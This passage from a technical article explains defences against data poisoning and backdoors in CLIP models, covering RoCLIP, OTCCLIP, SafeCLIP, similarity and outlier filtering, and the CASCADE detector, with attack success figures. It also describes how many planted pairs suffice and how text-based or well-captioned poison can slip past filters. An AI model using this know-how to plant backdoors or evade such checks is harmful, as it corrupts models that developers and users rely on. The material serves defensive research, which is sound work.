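The matching and the CLIP loss account for the protection, and the two fine-grained losses mainly improve accuracy. The difference between 0% and 12.5% is again two images if there were 16 targets, so it is weak evidence that optimal transport is the safer way to match. The poison rate is also uncertain, since the paper gives 0.05% for all datasets in one passage and 0.5% for CC1M in another. Attack success was 0% with pools of 1,024, 2,048 and 10,000 captions. Raising or lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 made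 the model less accurate and easier to poison, so the defence needs some tuning.

### How matching fails

A wrong neighbour turns a clean pair into a mislabelled one. In the deer experiment, most but not all clean images drew a caption from the right category. If one in ten drew a wrong one, a matching epoch on CC1M would contain 100,000 mislabelled pairs, compared with the 800 that the attacker planted for all 16 targets. These errors vary, so they don't implant a particular false association as an attack does. They still teach the model things that are untrue, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the method's main drawback.

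Even a correct match loses information. If a caption describing a young deer drinking at a lake is replaced with one that only mentions a deer, the text paired with the photograph omits its other details for that epoch.

Replacing captions this way works worst for images of rare subjects. A subject that occurs in one caption out of 100,000 has only about an 18% chance of being in a pool of 20,000 at any moment. The rest of the time, the model trains on the image with a caption about something else. Optimal transport can improve the choice among captions in the pool, but no similarity measure can retrieve a match that isn't there. A larger pool helps, but it proportionally increases the computation OTCCLIP needs for its search.

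The pool can also contain poisoned captions, because the queue adds every batch's original captions without checking them. In the CC1M experiment, each target had 50 planted captions among a million. If the queue updates after every batch, a pool of 20,000 holds one of them on average. When a copy of the target image comes up for matching, the pool has a roughly 63% chance of containing at least one of the other 49. In the backdoor experiment, with 150 planted pairs, the average is three. At a poison rate of 1%, it would be 200.

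Yang and colleagues' observation explains why a deer image should not be near ordinary truck captions, but it does not apply to the captions planted with that image, which the ordinary epochs train the model to bring closer to it. If one of these becomes more similar to the image than every other caption in the pool, the search returns it and the matching epoch trains on the poisoned association. This seems to happen seldom when matching is frequent, since RoCLIP with K = 2 kept targeted success at 12.5% even at a 1% poison rate. But in the SafeCLIP paper's tests on Visual Genome, a much smaller dataset, 37.5% of targeted attacks succeeded against RoCLIP with the same K.

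Both methods also leave a gap because they were designed for and tested on attacks that use mislabelled images and visual triggers, whereas the attacks in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) work through planted text. In a matching epoch, a manipulated caption is separated from its own image but still enters the queue, where the search can assign it to any clean image close to it.

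## Warming up on each modality and training only on trusted pairs: SafeCLIP

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP train on the planted captions in at least half of their epochs and rely on the matching epochs to limit the harm. SafeCLIP sorts the pairs before it applies the CLIP loss at full strength, and from then on applies that loss only to pairs whose image and caption seem to belong together. The sorting has to happen early because ordinary CLIP training makes poisoned pairs look like clean ones within a single epoch. Much of the method is therefore a warm-up that produces a usable similarity score without teaching the model the planted pairs.

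Yang and colleagues presented SafeCLIP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The first version of the paper, from October 2023, chose the trusted pairs by a simpler rule and included some experiments that are not in the final version. The similarly named *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi et al., 2024) addresses a different problem, removing not-safe-for-work concepts from vision-and-language models.

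### The steps in order

1. For five epochs, train the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone, using unimodal contrastive learning with a nearest-neighbour pool.
2. Go through all the pairs once with the CLIP loss at a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the usual 0.0005.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and caption of every pair, and fit a Gaussian mixture model with two components to these values.
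4. Put every pair that has a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the higher-similarity component into the safe set, and all other pairs into the risky set.
5. Train for one epoch with the CLIP loss on the safe set and the unimodal loss on the images and captions of the risky set.
6. Score the pairs again, enlarge the safe set by 1% of the dataset, and return to step 5 until training ends.

Yang and colleagues used these settings on every dataset in their main experiments and trained each model for 48 epochs. The batch size was 512 for CC1M and CC3M and 256 for the smaller datasets, MSCOCO and Visual Genome.

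### Five epochs without the pairing

In its usual form, unimodal contrastive learning on images takes two augmented versions of each picture, such as two different crops. It pulls their embeddings together and pushes them away from the embeddings of the other pictures in the batch. The text encoder can learn from altered versions of captions in the same way. SafeCLIP makes one change, borrowed from an earlier method for images called NNCLR. It replaces one of the two versions with that version's nearest neighbour in a pool of other embeddings:

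$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unimodal}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P}),z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P}),z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau)},\qquad \mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P})=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\lVert z_i-p\rVert_2$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image or caption, and $z_i^{+}$ is the embedding of an augmented version of it. The pool $\mathcal{P}$ is a first-in-first-out queue like RoCLIP's caption pool, but SafeCLIP keeps separate queues for images and captions and always takes a neighbour from the same modality. For a deer photograph, the loss is low when the photograph's neighbour is more similar to an augmented version of the photograph than to the rest of the batch.

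Suppose an attacker has again paired a photograph of a deer with the caption "a red truck on the highway". During these five epochs, the image encoder compares the photograph only with other photographs and moves it towards other deer. The text encoder moves the caption towards other captions about trucks. The false pairing does not appear in either loss, so the model can't learn it. The attack also becomes harder afterwards, because it has to pull the image or the caption out of an established cluster of deer photographs or truck captions.

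Ordinary unimodal learning gathers copies of one picture, or images that share a trigger, in a tight cluster of their own, which keeps them from joining their true category. The pool is meant to counter this by supplying neighbours to pair them with, which can come from outside the cluster. For example, a copied photo of a deer could be paired with a photo of a different deer.

This explanation is incomplete, because the pool may also contain copies. If a million pairs include 500 copies of the deer photograph, a pool of 20,000 images (2% of the dataset, as in RoCLIP) would contain ten of them on average, and the nearest neighbour of a copy would usually be another copy. Yang and colleagues do not give SafeCLIP's pool size, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

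The pool helps in practice, at least when there is a lot of poison. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues planted either 100 or 500 captions for each of 16 target images in CC1M and measured how much of the poison ended up among the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. With 100 captions per target, the pool made no clear difference, but with 500 it reduced that share by 7.3 percentage points. In the final version, removing the pool raised the success rate of targeted poisoning from 0% to 12.5% on CC1M and to 25% on both MSCOCO and Visual Genome. If each test had 16 targets, as in the main experiments, these rates correspond to two, four and four images. Any one of these differences could be chance, but a total of ten successful attacks out of 48, against none with the pool, is unlikely to be.

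### One pass of the CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual rate

After the five epochs, deer photographs lie near one another and so do captions about deer, but no step has connected the two encoders. A photograph and its caption can have almost any similarity, so the developer can't yet use similarity to sort pairs. The low-rate pass connects the encoders. CC1M has about 1,950 batches of 512 pairs, so one pass at a hundredth of the usual learning rate moves the model's weights very roughly as far as 20 ordinary batches would.

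Such small steps separate clean pairs from poisoned ones because the updates from clean pairs reinforce one another. Each clean photograph of a deer pulls the cluster of deer images towards the cluster of deer captions, and thousands of these small pulls add up. The planted pair pulls its image towards truck captions, against this movement, so its similarity stays low. The same reasoning suggests that the separation weakens as the attacker plants more copies, since their pulls also add up.

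Yang and colleagues describe the unimodal epochs as pushing poisoned images away from their captions. Strictly, those epochs can't do so directly, because neither unimodal loss compares an image with a caption. Their own ablation suggests that the gap opens during the low-rate pass. They varied both parts of the warm-up and measured the share of the poisoned pairs that entered the safe set:

| Warm-up | Poisoned pairs in the safe set |
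|---|---|
| Standard (five unimodal epochs, one low-rate pass) | 0.09% |
| Only one unimodal epoch | 1% |
| Ten unimodal epochs | 0.03% |
| No low-rate pass | 12.28% |
| Two low-rate passes | 6.8% |

After unimodal training alone, the similarity score is almost no help in identifying the pairs an attacker planted. Without the low-rate pass, 12.28% of the poison entered the safe set. Picking the same number of pairs at random would let in a similar share, since the safe set holds between 7% and 18% of the data at the standard threshold, depending on the dataset. Similarly, in the first version of the paper, 27.5% of the poison ended up in the top 30% of pairs when Yang and colleagues skipped the pass.

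The unimodal epochs still matter because they build the clusters that the low-rate pass then connects. Increasing them from one to five cut the remaining poison from 1% to 0.09%. Another five reduced it only to 0.03%, a small gain for the extra computation.

The 6.8% for a second pass may be left over from an earlier measurement. The first version of the paper gives the same figure, but as the share of the poison in the top 30% of pairs, a much larger group than the final method's safe set. The other four values in the table changed between the two versions. In the earlier table, one pass left 0.8% of the poison in the top 30%, so a second pass makes the sorting worse in both versions, but how much worse under the final method is unclear.

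A test of the learning rate adds to this doubt. Yang and colleagues ran the pass at 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005 on CC1M, MSCOCO and Visual Genome, and no targeted attack succeeded in any of the nine runs. The highest rate moves the weights about five times as far as two passes at the standard rate, so if two standard passes were enough to ruin the sorting, this setting should have caused trouble too. The later steps may remove much of the poison that gets into the safe set at the start. A developer does not have to tune this rate precisely, although a lower rate did improve the sorting in the first version. It raised the share of the poison sorted correctly by 0.9 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.01% and by 3.3 points at 0.05%.

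### Sorting the pairs with a Gaussian mixture

SafeCLIP now has one similarity for each pair and has to decide which are high enough to trust. A fixed cut-off would be hard to choose in advance, because the range of similarities depends on the dataset and the warm-up. SafeCLIP instead uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats a set of numbers as draws from several overlapping bell curves and estimates those curves from the numbers. With two curves, the density of a similarity s is

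$$f(s)=\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2),\qquad \mu_1<\mu_2,\quad \pi_1+\pi_2=1$$

where $\mathcal{N}(s;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the data that belong to each curve. The probability that pair i, with similarity $s_i$, belongs to the upper curve is

$$p_i=\frac{\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

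SafeCLIP fits the curves with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts from a guess at both curves and computes $p_i$ for every pair. It then re-estimates each curve's mean, width and share, weighting each pair by its probability of belonging to that curve. It repeats these two steps until the curves stop changing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lower curve holds 70% of the pairs around a mean of 0.10, the upper curve holds 30% around a mean of 0.24, and both have a standard deviation of 0.06. A pair enters the safe set if its probability of belonging to the upper curve is above 0.9, which here requires a similarity of about 0.25 or more. A pair with a similarity of 0.30 has a probability of 0.99 and is included. A pair at 0.24, the mean of the upper curve, has a probability of 0.87 and is left out, so fewer than half of the pairs in the upper curve enter the safe set.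 The planted deer photograph, with a similarity of 0.12 to its truck caption, has a probability of 0.06 and is also left out.

The two curves describe ordinary web data, in which some captions fit their images well and many do not. They don't separate clean pairs from poisoned ones, because at a poison rate of 0.05% the planted pairs are far too few to form their own curve and make up only a tiny part of the lower one. $p_i$ therefore estimates how well a caption fits its image relative to the rest of the dataset, and SafeCLIP treats a planted pair as untrusted for the same reason as a pair with a careless but honest caption.

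The first version of the method took the 15% of pairs with the highest similarity as the safe set. The mixture lets the size of the set vary with the data. The table gives the size of the safe set as a share of the dataset and the poison rate Yang and colleagues report for it. The starting poison rate was 0.05%.

| Threshold | CC1M | MSCOCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8%; 0% | 0.7%; 0% | 0.0%; 0% |
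| 0.9 | 11.4%; 0.000375% | 10.3%; 0.0025% | 7.2%; 0% |
| 0.7 | 29.0%; 0.00313% | 42.3%; 0.0113% | 45.3%; 0.0075% |
| 0.5 | 45.2%; 0.00625% | 62.7%; 0.0213% | 65.6%; 0.0188% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 gives the CLIP loss four to nine times as many pairs at the start, but it also multiplies the poison rate by 17 on CC1M and by more than 8 on MSCOCO. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 leaves no poison in the safe set, but halves the set on CC1M and shrinks it to roughly 560 pairs on MSCOCO. On Visual Genome the safe set is empty at 0.95, so the model has no pairs from which to learn the link between images and captions.

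On Visual Genome, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 shrinks the safe set from 7.2% of the data to nothing, which means the two curves overlap so heavily that hardly any pair clearly belongs to the upper one. Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 after extensive experiments on these datasets, where they knew which pairs were planted. A developer with a new dataset can't measure the poison rate, but can check the size of the safe set. On the four main datasets, a threshold of 0.9 put 7% to 18% of the data in the safe set. A size far outside that range suggests that the mixture has fitted differently than in these experiments.

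### How much poison the CC1M safe set contains

CC1M has a million pairs, so a poison rate of 0.05% means 500 planted pairs. The safe set holds 11.4% of the data, or 114,000 pairs, and Yang and colleagues give its poison rate as 0.000375%. That rate works out to 0.43 of a pair if it is a share of the safe set, or 3.75 pairs if it is a share of the whole dataset. Neither is a whole number, and Yang and colleagues do not state which total they used.

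The MSCOCO results suggest that the rates are percentages of the whole dataset. It has 80,000 pairs, and a poison rate of 0.05% means 40 of them are planted. Multiplying the rates at thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 by 80,000 gives 2, 9 and 17 pairs, all whole numbers allowing for rounding in the reported rates, while multiplying them by the sizes of the safe sets gives 0.2, 3.8 and 10.7. However, in the warm-up ablation, 0.09% of the poison remains in the safe set, which is 0.45 of a pair out of 500 and fits the smaller reading for CC1M. The two parts of the paper may come from different runs or use different definitions.

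The fractions make sense if the rates are averages. The appendix describes them as "per attack", and the targeted attack has 16 target images. In the first version of the paper, a rate of 0.05% meant 500 planted captions for each target, or 8,000 in total. If the final version counts the same way, 3.75 pairs per target would be 60 pairs in total.

On any of these readings, SafeCLIP keeps more than 99% of the poisoned pairs out of the CC1M safe set, but it also keeps out 88.6% of the clean pairs. On the larger estimate, 0.75% of the poisoned pairs get in, compared with 11.4% of the clean ones, so a poisoned pair is about 15 times less likely to enter. On MSCOCO, the same reading gives 5% of the poisoned pairs and 10.3% of the clean ones, so a poisoned pair is about half as likely to enter. The warm-up may therefore separate poisoned pairs from clean ones much less well on small datasets than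 the low poison rates suggest.

The three or four poisoned pairs that remain after the first split might still occasionally be enough for an attack to work, since 40% of Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks on CC3M succeeded with three. The protection therefore also depends on the steps that follow.

### Training on both sets

Once it has the two sets, SafeCLIP trains with the sum of two losses:

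$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(S)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{unimodal}}(R)$$

Here S is the safe set and R is the risky set. SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss only to the safe set, with the same image and caption augmentations as RoCLIP. These augmentations improve accuracy and weaken any planted pairs that ended up in the safe set. SafeCLIP applies the unimodal loss to the images and captions of the risky set, again using the nearest-neighbour pools.

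SafeCLIP keeps the risky pairs because only the link between image and caption is suspect, and each half is still usable on its own. The unimodal loss lets the image encoder learn from the deer photograph and the text encoder learn from "a red truck on the highway" without using the link between them. On CC1M, the risky set starts with 886,000 pairs, and even if all 8,000 planted captions of the larger count were among them, more than 99% would be clean. Deleting these pairs would throw away most of the dataset to remove a few hundred or a few thousand bad examples.

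Continuing to train on the risky set with the unimodal loss also helps to protect the model from poisoning. This training keeps the planted deer image similar to other deer images, while the safe pairs teach the model to match deer images with deer captions, so the planted image's similarity to its truck caption stays low. When Yang and colleagues left out the unimodal loss on the risky set, targeted attacks succeeded on two of 16 images (12.5%) on each of CC1M, MSCOCO and Visual Genome, against none with the full method. Getting the same result on three datasets is more convincing than a single run, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

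Unimodal learning does not protect the model if the CLIP loss still covers every pair. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues tested this combination by adapting CleanCLIP, which repairs already poisoned models, to train from scratch. With 100 planted captions per target, 87.5% of targeted attacks succeeded, against 93.75% without a defence. With 200 backdoored images, the success rate was 66.7%, against 54.3% for undefended CLIP. Their explanation is that unimodal learning draws the images with the trigger together, which makes it easier for the CLIP loss to attach the whole cluster to the attacker's captions.

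### Re-scoring the pairs and enlarging the safe set

A model trained on a tenth of the pairs would be inaccurate, so SafeCLIP uses more of them as training goes on. The threshold of 0.9 sets only the starting size of the safe set. At the end of each epoch, SafeCLIP scores and ranks the pairs again and takes the top m% as the new safe set, with m rising by 1 each time. On CC1M, m starts at 11.4 and ends between 53 and 59, depending on whether the 48 epochs include the warm-up.

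SafeCLIP chooses the safe set afresh in every epoch, so a pair can also leave it. A planted pair that enters by accident trains with the CLIP loss for one epoch, then returns to the risky set if clean pairs overtake it in the ranking. The ranking should improve over time, since each epoch of clean training raises the similarity of the clean pairs still in the risky set. A photograph of a deer in fog with a plain caption may score badly after the warm-up but well ten epochs later. The first version of the paper offers some support for this, reporting that the poison rate among the pairs used for the CLIP loss fell from 0.08% before the warm-up to 0.018% after it, then gradually to 0% as the safe set grew.

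The safe set must not grow too fast. In another experiment from the first version, on 100,000 pairs with 480 planted ones, raising the growth from 1 to 5 percentage points an epoch increased the success of targeted poisoning by 37.5 points, or six images out of 16. Much of this increase may have come from the safe set growing to include every pair. A set that starts at 15% and grows by 5 points an epoch covers the whole dataset after 17 epochs. If the run lasted 32 epochs like the others in that version, training applied the CLIP loss to every planted pair for about half of the run. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of fast growth from the effect of eventually including the whole dataset.

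Even at 1 percentage point an epoch, the CC1M safe set would grow to include all the data, including the poisoned pairs, after 89 epochs. A developer who wants to train for much longer than Yang and colleagues did should cap the safe set well below 100% of the data, although they do not test a cap.

To save time, Yang and colleagues re-score only the 30% of pairs that ranked highest in the previous epoch. On CC1M, the safe set outgrows that 30% after about 19 rounds, and from then on part of it must come from pairs with older scores. In the first version of the paper, they recomputed all the similarities periodically, for example every five epochs. The final version doesn't mention this step, but keeping it would be a sensible precaution.

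The other detail is that the pseudocode refits the mixture model every epoch and ranks pairs by $p_i$, whereas the paper's account of running time includes only one fit. Ranking by similarity gives the same order as ranking by $p_i$ if the two curves are equally wide. If the curve with the lower mean is wider, the formula for $p_i$ can give the highest similarities a lower probability than slightly smaller ones, because a wide curve has more of its mass far from its mean. Sorting by similarity after the first split avoids both this problem and the repeated fitting.

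### Results against attacks

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on CC1M, CC3M and two smaller datasets, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. MSCOCO contains 80,000 photographs of everyday scenes, and they used one caption per image. Visual Genome has descriptions of separate regions of each image, and they joined five of these into one caption. They used a ResNet-50 image encoder throughout, with a poison rate of 0.05% for targeted poisoning and BadNet and 0.15% for the other backdoors. Each table cell gives the attack success rate on undefended CLIP, followed by the rate with SafeCLIP.

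| Attack | CC1M | CC3M | MSCOCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% → 0% | 93.75% → 0% | 62.5% → 0% | 62.5% → 0% |
| BadNet | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 31.0% → 0% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Label-consistent | 71.0% → 0% | 58.3% → 0% | 71.6% → 0% | 28.6% → 0% |
| Blended | 99.3% → 0% | 100% → 0.3% | 95.3% → 2% | 90.3% → 5% |
| WaNet | 96.3% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 7.6% → 0% | 18.6% → 0% |

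For targeted poisoning, a 0% success rate on one dataset means that none of 16 images fooled the model. With so few images, a true success rate as high as 17% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. Over all four datasets, the count is 0 out of 64, which makes a true rate above about 5% unlikely if SafeCLIP works equally well on each. Without the defence, 10 to 15 of the 16 images on each dataset fooled the model, so the defence clearly has a large effect.

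Some of the backdoor results are weak tests of the defence because the attack rarely worked even without it. On undefended models, BadNet succeeded in only 1.3% of cases on Visual Genome, and WaNet in 7.6% on MSCOCO. The evidence that the defence works against these two backdoors comes mostly from CC1M and CC3M, where both succeeded in at least 96% of cases without a defence.

Blended was the only attack that still had any success against SafeCLIP, mainly on the smaller datasets. Yang and colleagues do not investigate why, but there are two plausible explanations. Random cropping can cut off BadNet's small patch but leaves most of Blended's noise pattern in place, and the smaller datasets have fewer clean pairs to establish the clusters that the warm-up relies on.

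The label-consistent result is also hard to attribute to the similarity filter. As with RoCLIP, the planted pairs have true captions, so there is no obvious reason for them to score badly, and augmentation and the nearest-neighbour pool may explain more of the result. A natural way for an attacker to get past any filter of this kind is to use captions that fit their images better than randomly chosen ones, and the text-based attack in *ToxicTextCLIP*, which a later section covers, does bypass SafeCLIP.

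The mixture model may contribute less to these results than the rest of the procedure. The first version, which used the fixed 15% rule and trained for 32 epochs on CC1M, was almost as effective. Targeted attacks succeeded in 0% of cases with 100 planted captions per target and in 6.25% (one image out of 16) with 500, and no backdoor attack succeeded with either 200 or 500 triggered images. The mixture is more likely to have an advantage on datasets such as Visual Genome, where a fixed 15% would have been twice the size of the safe set that the mixture chose.

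Yang and colleagues also tested SafeCLIP after replacing the ResNet-50 image encoder, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that processes each picture as a sequence of 32 × 32-pixel squares. With the same settings and a poison rate of 0.05%, targeted poisoning and BadNet both had a success rate of 0%. Yang and colleagues did not report how often these two attacks succeed on an undefended model of this type, or test the Blended attack on it. The result therefore supports using SafeCLIP's settings with a vision transformer, but does not show how much protection they add.

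## Filtering the data before training or repairing the model after it

RoCLIP, OTCCLIP and SafeCLIP all change how the model trains. A developer can instead keep ordinary CLIP training and remove the poisoned pairs from the data beforehand, or train on everything and then remove the false association from the finished model.

Filtering requires a way to score every pair. The methods below get their scores either from a CLIP-style model that is already clean or from a full training run on the suspect data. Repair requires the poisoned model and usually tens or hundreds of thousands of images or image-caption pairs that the developer knows are clean, which is much less data than the original training set. Repair does not require the original training data, so it is the only option for somebody who downloaded another group's model.

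A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned pairs to be worth running. In *CleanCLIP*, 75 pairs with the BadNet patch among the 3 million of CC3M, or 0.0025%, gave the attack a 95% success rate. Carlini and Terzis got only 50% from 300 pairs, so the number needed depends on the training setup. If 75 pairs are enough, a filter that caught 90% of 1,500 planted pairs would still leave 150, twice as many as the attacker needs. *CleanCLIP* also tests Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method that flags examples with unusually low loss during training and then makes the model unlearn them. It flagged 65% of 1,500 BadNet pairs, but the backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time.

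### Dropping pairs with low similarity

Ziqing Yang, Xinlei He and colleagues proposed the simplest filter in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), a study of poisoning during fine-tuning. The developer embeds every image and caption with a CLIP model trained on clean data and drops the pairs with the lowest cosine similarity. The clean model never trained on the planted pairs, so it should give a low similarity to a deer photograph paired with a caption about a truck.

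Someone training CLIP from scratch may not have a clean model to filter the data with, so Yang and colleagues tested filtering during pretraining, using the partly trained model to filter the pairs. This is the CC1M test described earlier, in which setting the threshold relied on knowing which pairs were planted. The table gives the share of clean pairs that the filter discarded.

| Poison rate | Clean pairs lost when removing 75% of the poison | When removing 85% | When removing 95% |
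|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 23.3% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

At poison rates of 0.1% and above, this filter does worse than deleting 75% of all pairs at random. After one epoch, a quarter of the poisoned pairs already had a higher similarity than 98% of the clean pairs.

Yang and colleagues then trained models on the data left by the two mildest filters, which had discarded 15.7% and 23.3% of the clean pairs at a poison rate of 0.005%. Targeted poisoning still succeeded for 58.3% of the targets according to their table, or 53.8% according to their text, compared with 93.75% without a filter. The first two figures match 7 images out of 12 and 7 out of 13, so the sample was small. If each target had 50 planted captions, as in their main experiment, removing 85% of them would leave seven or eight, more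 than the three with which Carlini and Terzis reached a 40% success rate.

This test doesn't show how well the filter works when a clean model scores the pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, using CC3M and nine backdoor attacks at a poison rate of 0.5%. To catch every poisoned pair, the filter had to discard an average of 46% of the clean pairs (29% to 65%, depending on the attack). That is about half the 97% lost at the same poison rate when the half-trained model did the scoring.

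It is hard to know whether any large CLIP model is clean, since OpenAI collected its own training data from the web without review. But a model used for filtering only has to be free of the particular association this attacker planted. An older model trained on other data usually will be, unless the attacker's images were already online when that data was collected.

### Looking for images with sparse neighbourhoods

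Huang and colleagues first train an ordinary CLIP model on the untrusted data, letting the attack succeed. They use this model to score every image by how isolated its embedding is, and delete the most isolated images together with their captions. They then train a second model from scratch on the rest.

The score starts from the k-distance, the distance from an embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. Images with the same trigger form a tight cluster far from other images, so their k-distances would be short if the search covered the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues search only a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with k = 16. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. A triggered image therefore rarely shares its batch with another one, so its 16 nearest neighbours are usually distant clean images.

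Some clean images are also far from their neighbours, for example because they show a rare subject. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an image's k-distance with the k-distances of its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here q is the embedding under test and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbours. If a triggered deer photograph has a k-distance of 0.9 and its neighbours all have 0.5, its score is 1.8. A clean photograph in an evenly spread region scores near 1. A variant, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each neighbour's ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how fast the number of points grows with distance from that neighbour. With a dimensionality of 3, the 1.8 becomes 5.8.

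Huang and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a planted image gets a higher score than a clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO's AUC was between 97% and 99.96% on ten attacks, and SLOF did equally well. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, DAO's AUC ranged from 71% to 98% and was lowest for triggered images with true captions. Huang and colleagues suggest detecting planted images with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the filtered data.

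The similarity split that SafeCLIP uses during training had AUCs between 46% and 86% in the same ResNet-50 test. The AUC was 47% for triggered images with true captions, which fits the expectation that a similarity score can't detect them. AUC is a harsh measure for SafeCLIP, which needs only about the top tenth of its ranking to be clean.

The comparison of trained models is more direct. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained, either with the CLIP loss alone or with an added unimodal loss that uses nearest neighbours. They also ran RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on the unfiltered data. The table gives success rates for most of their attacks. They poisoned 0.01% of the data for the patch attack and for targeted poisoning, 0.07% for the patch attack with true captions, and 0.1% for the rest.

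| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtered, CLIP loss | Filtered, added unimodal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, true captions | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour filter ("Nashville") | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Three triggers, one target class | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
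| Three triggers, several target classes | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

SafeCLIP did much worse here than in its creators' experiments, where the Blended attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on CC3M and targeted poisoning never succeeded. The two groups used different triggers and training settings, and it is unclear which difference matters. For targeted poisoning, Huang and colleagues attacked a single image, so each figure in the last row reflects one success or one failure. Even so, these results suggest that SafeCLIP's near-zero rates may not carry over to a new setup.

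Deleting 10% of the data is crude because most of the deleted pairs are clean. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of the pairs in CC3M, and they removed 230,000 of these to get rid of at most 2,300 planted ones. Removing 1% was enough to defend against the patch trigger, and removing about 5% was enough for the other triggers. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because many of the most isolated images were junk. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", paired with the original images' captions.

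The detector also found what looked like a backdoor, although nobody is known to have planted it. Similar images, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", occur 798 times in the dataset, or about 0.03% of it. Huang and colleagues optimised a pattern to make a model match any image to that caption. When they pasted it onto ImageNet photographs, it worked 92% of the time on their own model and 99% of the time on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained on the larger CC12M dataset. An optimised pattern can mislead a clean model too, so these rates support the backdoor explanation but don't prove it. The finding means that a filter is useful to an ordinary developer even if nobody has attacked the data.

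Scoring all of CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 11.2 hours for an earlier detector, Cognitive Distillation. The 15 minutes do not include training the first model, which takes about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 400 on CC12M. Because a second model must also be trained, this form of filtering roughly doubles the computing time needed for training.

The method should also become less effective as the attacker plants more pairs. At a poison rate of 1%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 20 planted pairs, more than the 16 neighbours (k = 16) the score uses, so all of a triggered image's nearest neighbours can be other triggered images. Huang and colleagues show that the k-distances of planted images shrink as the rate rises, but report that detection still works at rates up to 10%. Setting k above the largest number of planted images likely to share a batch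 would be a simple precaution, since they found the score stable for k up to 256.

### CASCADE: a consistency score followed by a conformal test

Chen and colleagues' two-stage detector, CASCADE, avoids the first training run. It uses pretrained image and text encoders, so it again requires a clean CLIP. They measured that it adds 12 minutes to training on CC3M.

The first stage asks how well a caption fits the image compared with a caption that a machine would write for it. A small network from the captioning model ClipCap turns the image embedding x into a text embedding $\hat t$ that describes the picture. The consistency score compares its similarity to the image with that of the real caption t:

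$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x,\hat t\,)-\cos(x,t)\right|$$

Suppose a photograph of a deer has a similarity of 0.30 to its generated text (all numbers here are invented). A genuine caption about a deer might score 0.27, giving a Δ of 0.03, while the planted caption "a photo of a truck" might score 0.10, giving a Δ of 0.20. A vague but genuine caption like "a lovely morning" might score 0.18, giving a Δ of 0.12, and the filter could either keep or remove it.

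CASCADE fits a mixture of three bell curves to these scores. It accepts a pair as clean if its probability of belonging to the curve with the lowest mean is above 0.8. It treats the 100 pairs with the largest Δ as poisoned and sends all other pairs to the second stage.

The second stage uses conformal prediction, a way of turning almost any score into a decision with a known error rate. It compares a new example's score with the scores of a reference set and asks how extreme the new one is. CASCADE's reference set is the 100 captions from the pairs it has just labelled as poisoned. The score α of a caption is one minus its average cosine similarity to the reference captions. Attackers tend to write many captions about one target class, so a planted caption should have a low score. The p-value is

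$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{q+1}$$

where q = 100 and $\alpha_i$ is the score of the i-th reference caption against the other 99. The hypothesis under test is that the pair is poisoned, and CASCADE accepts a pair as clean only if p is at most a chosen level ε.

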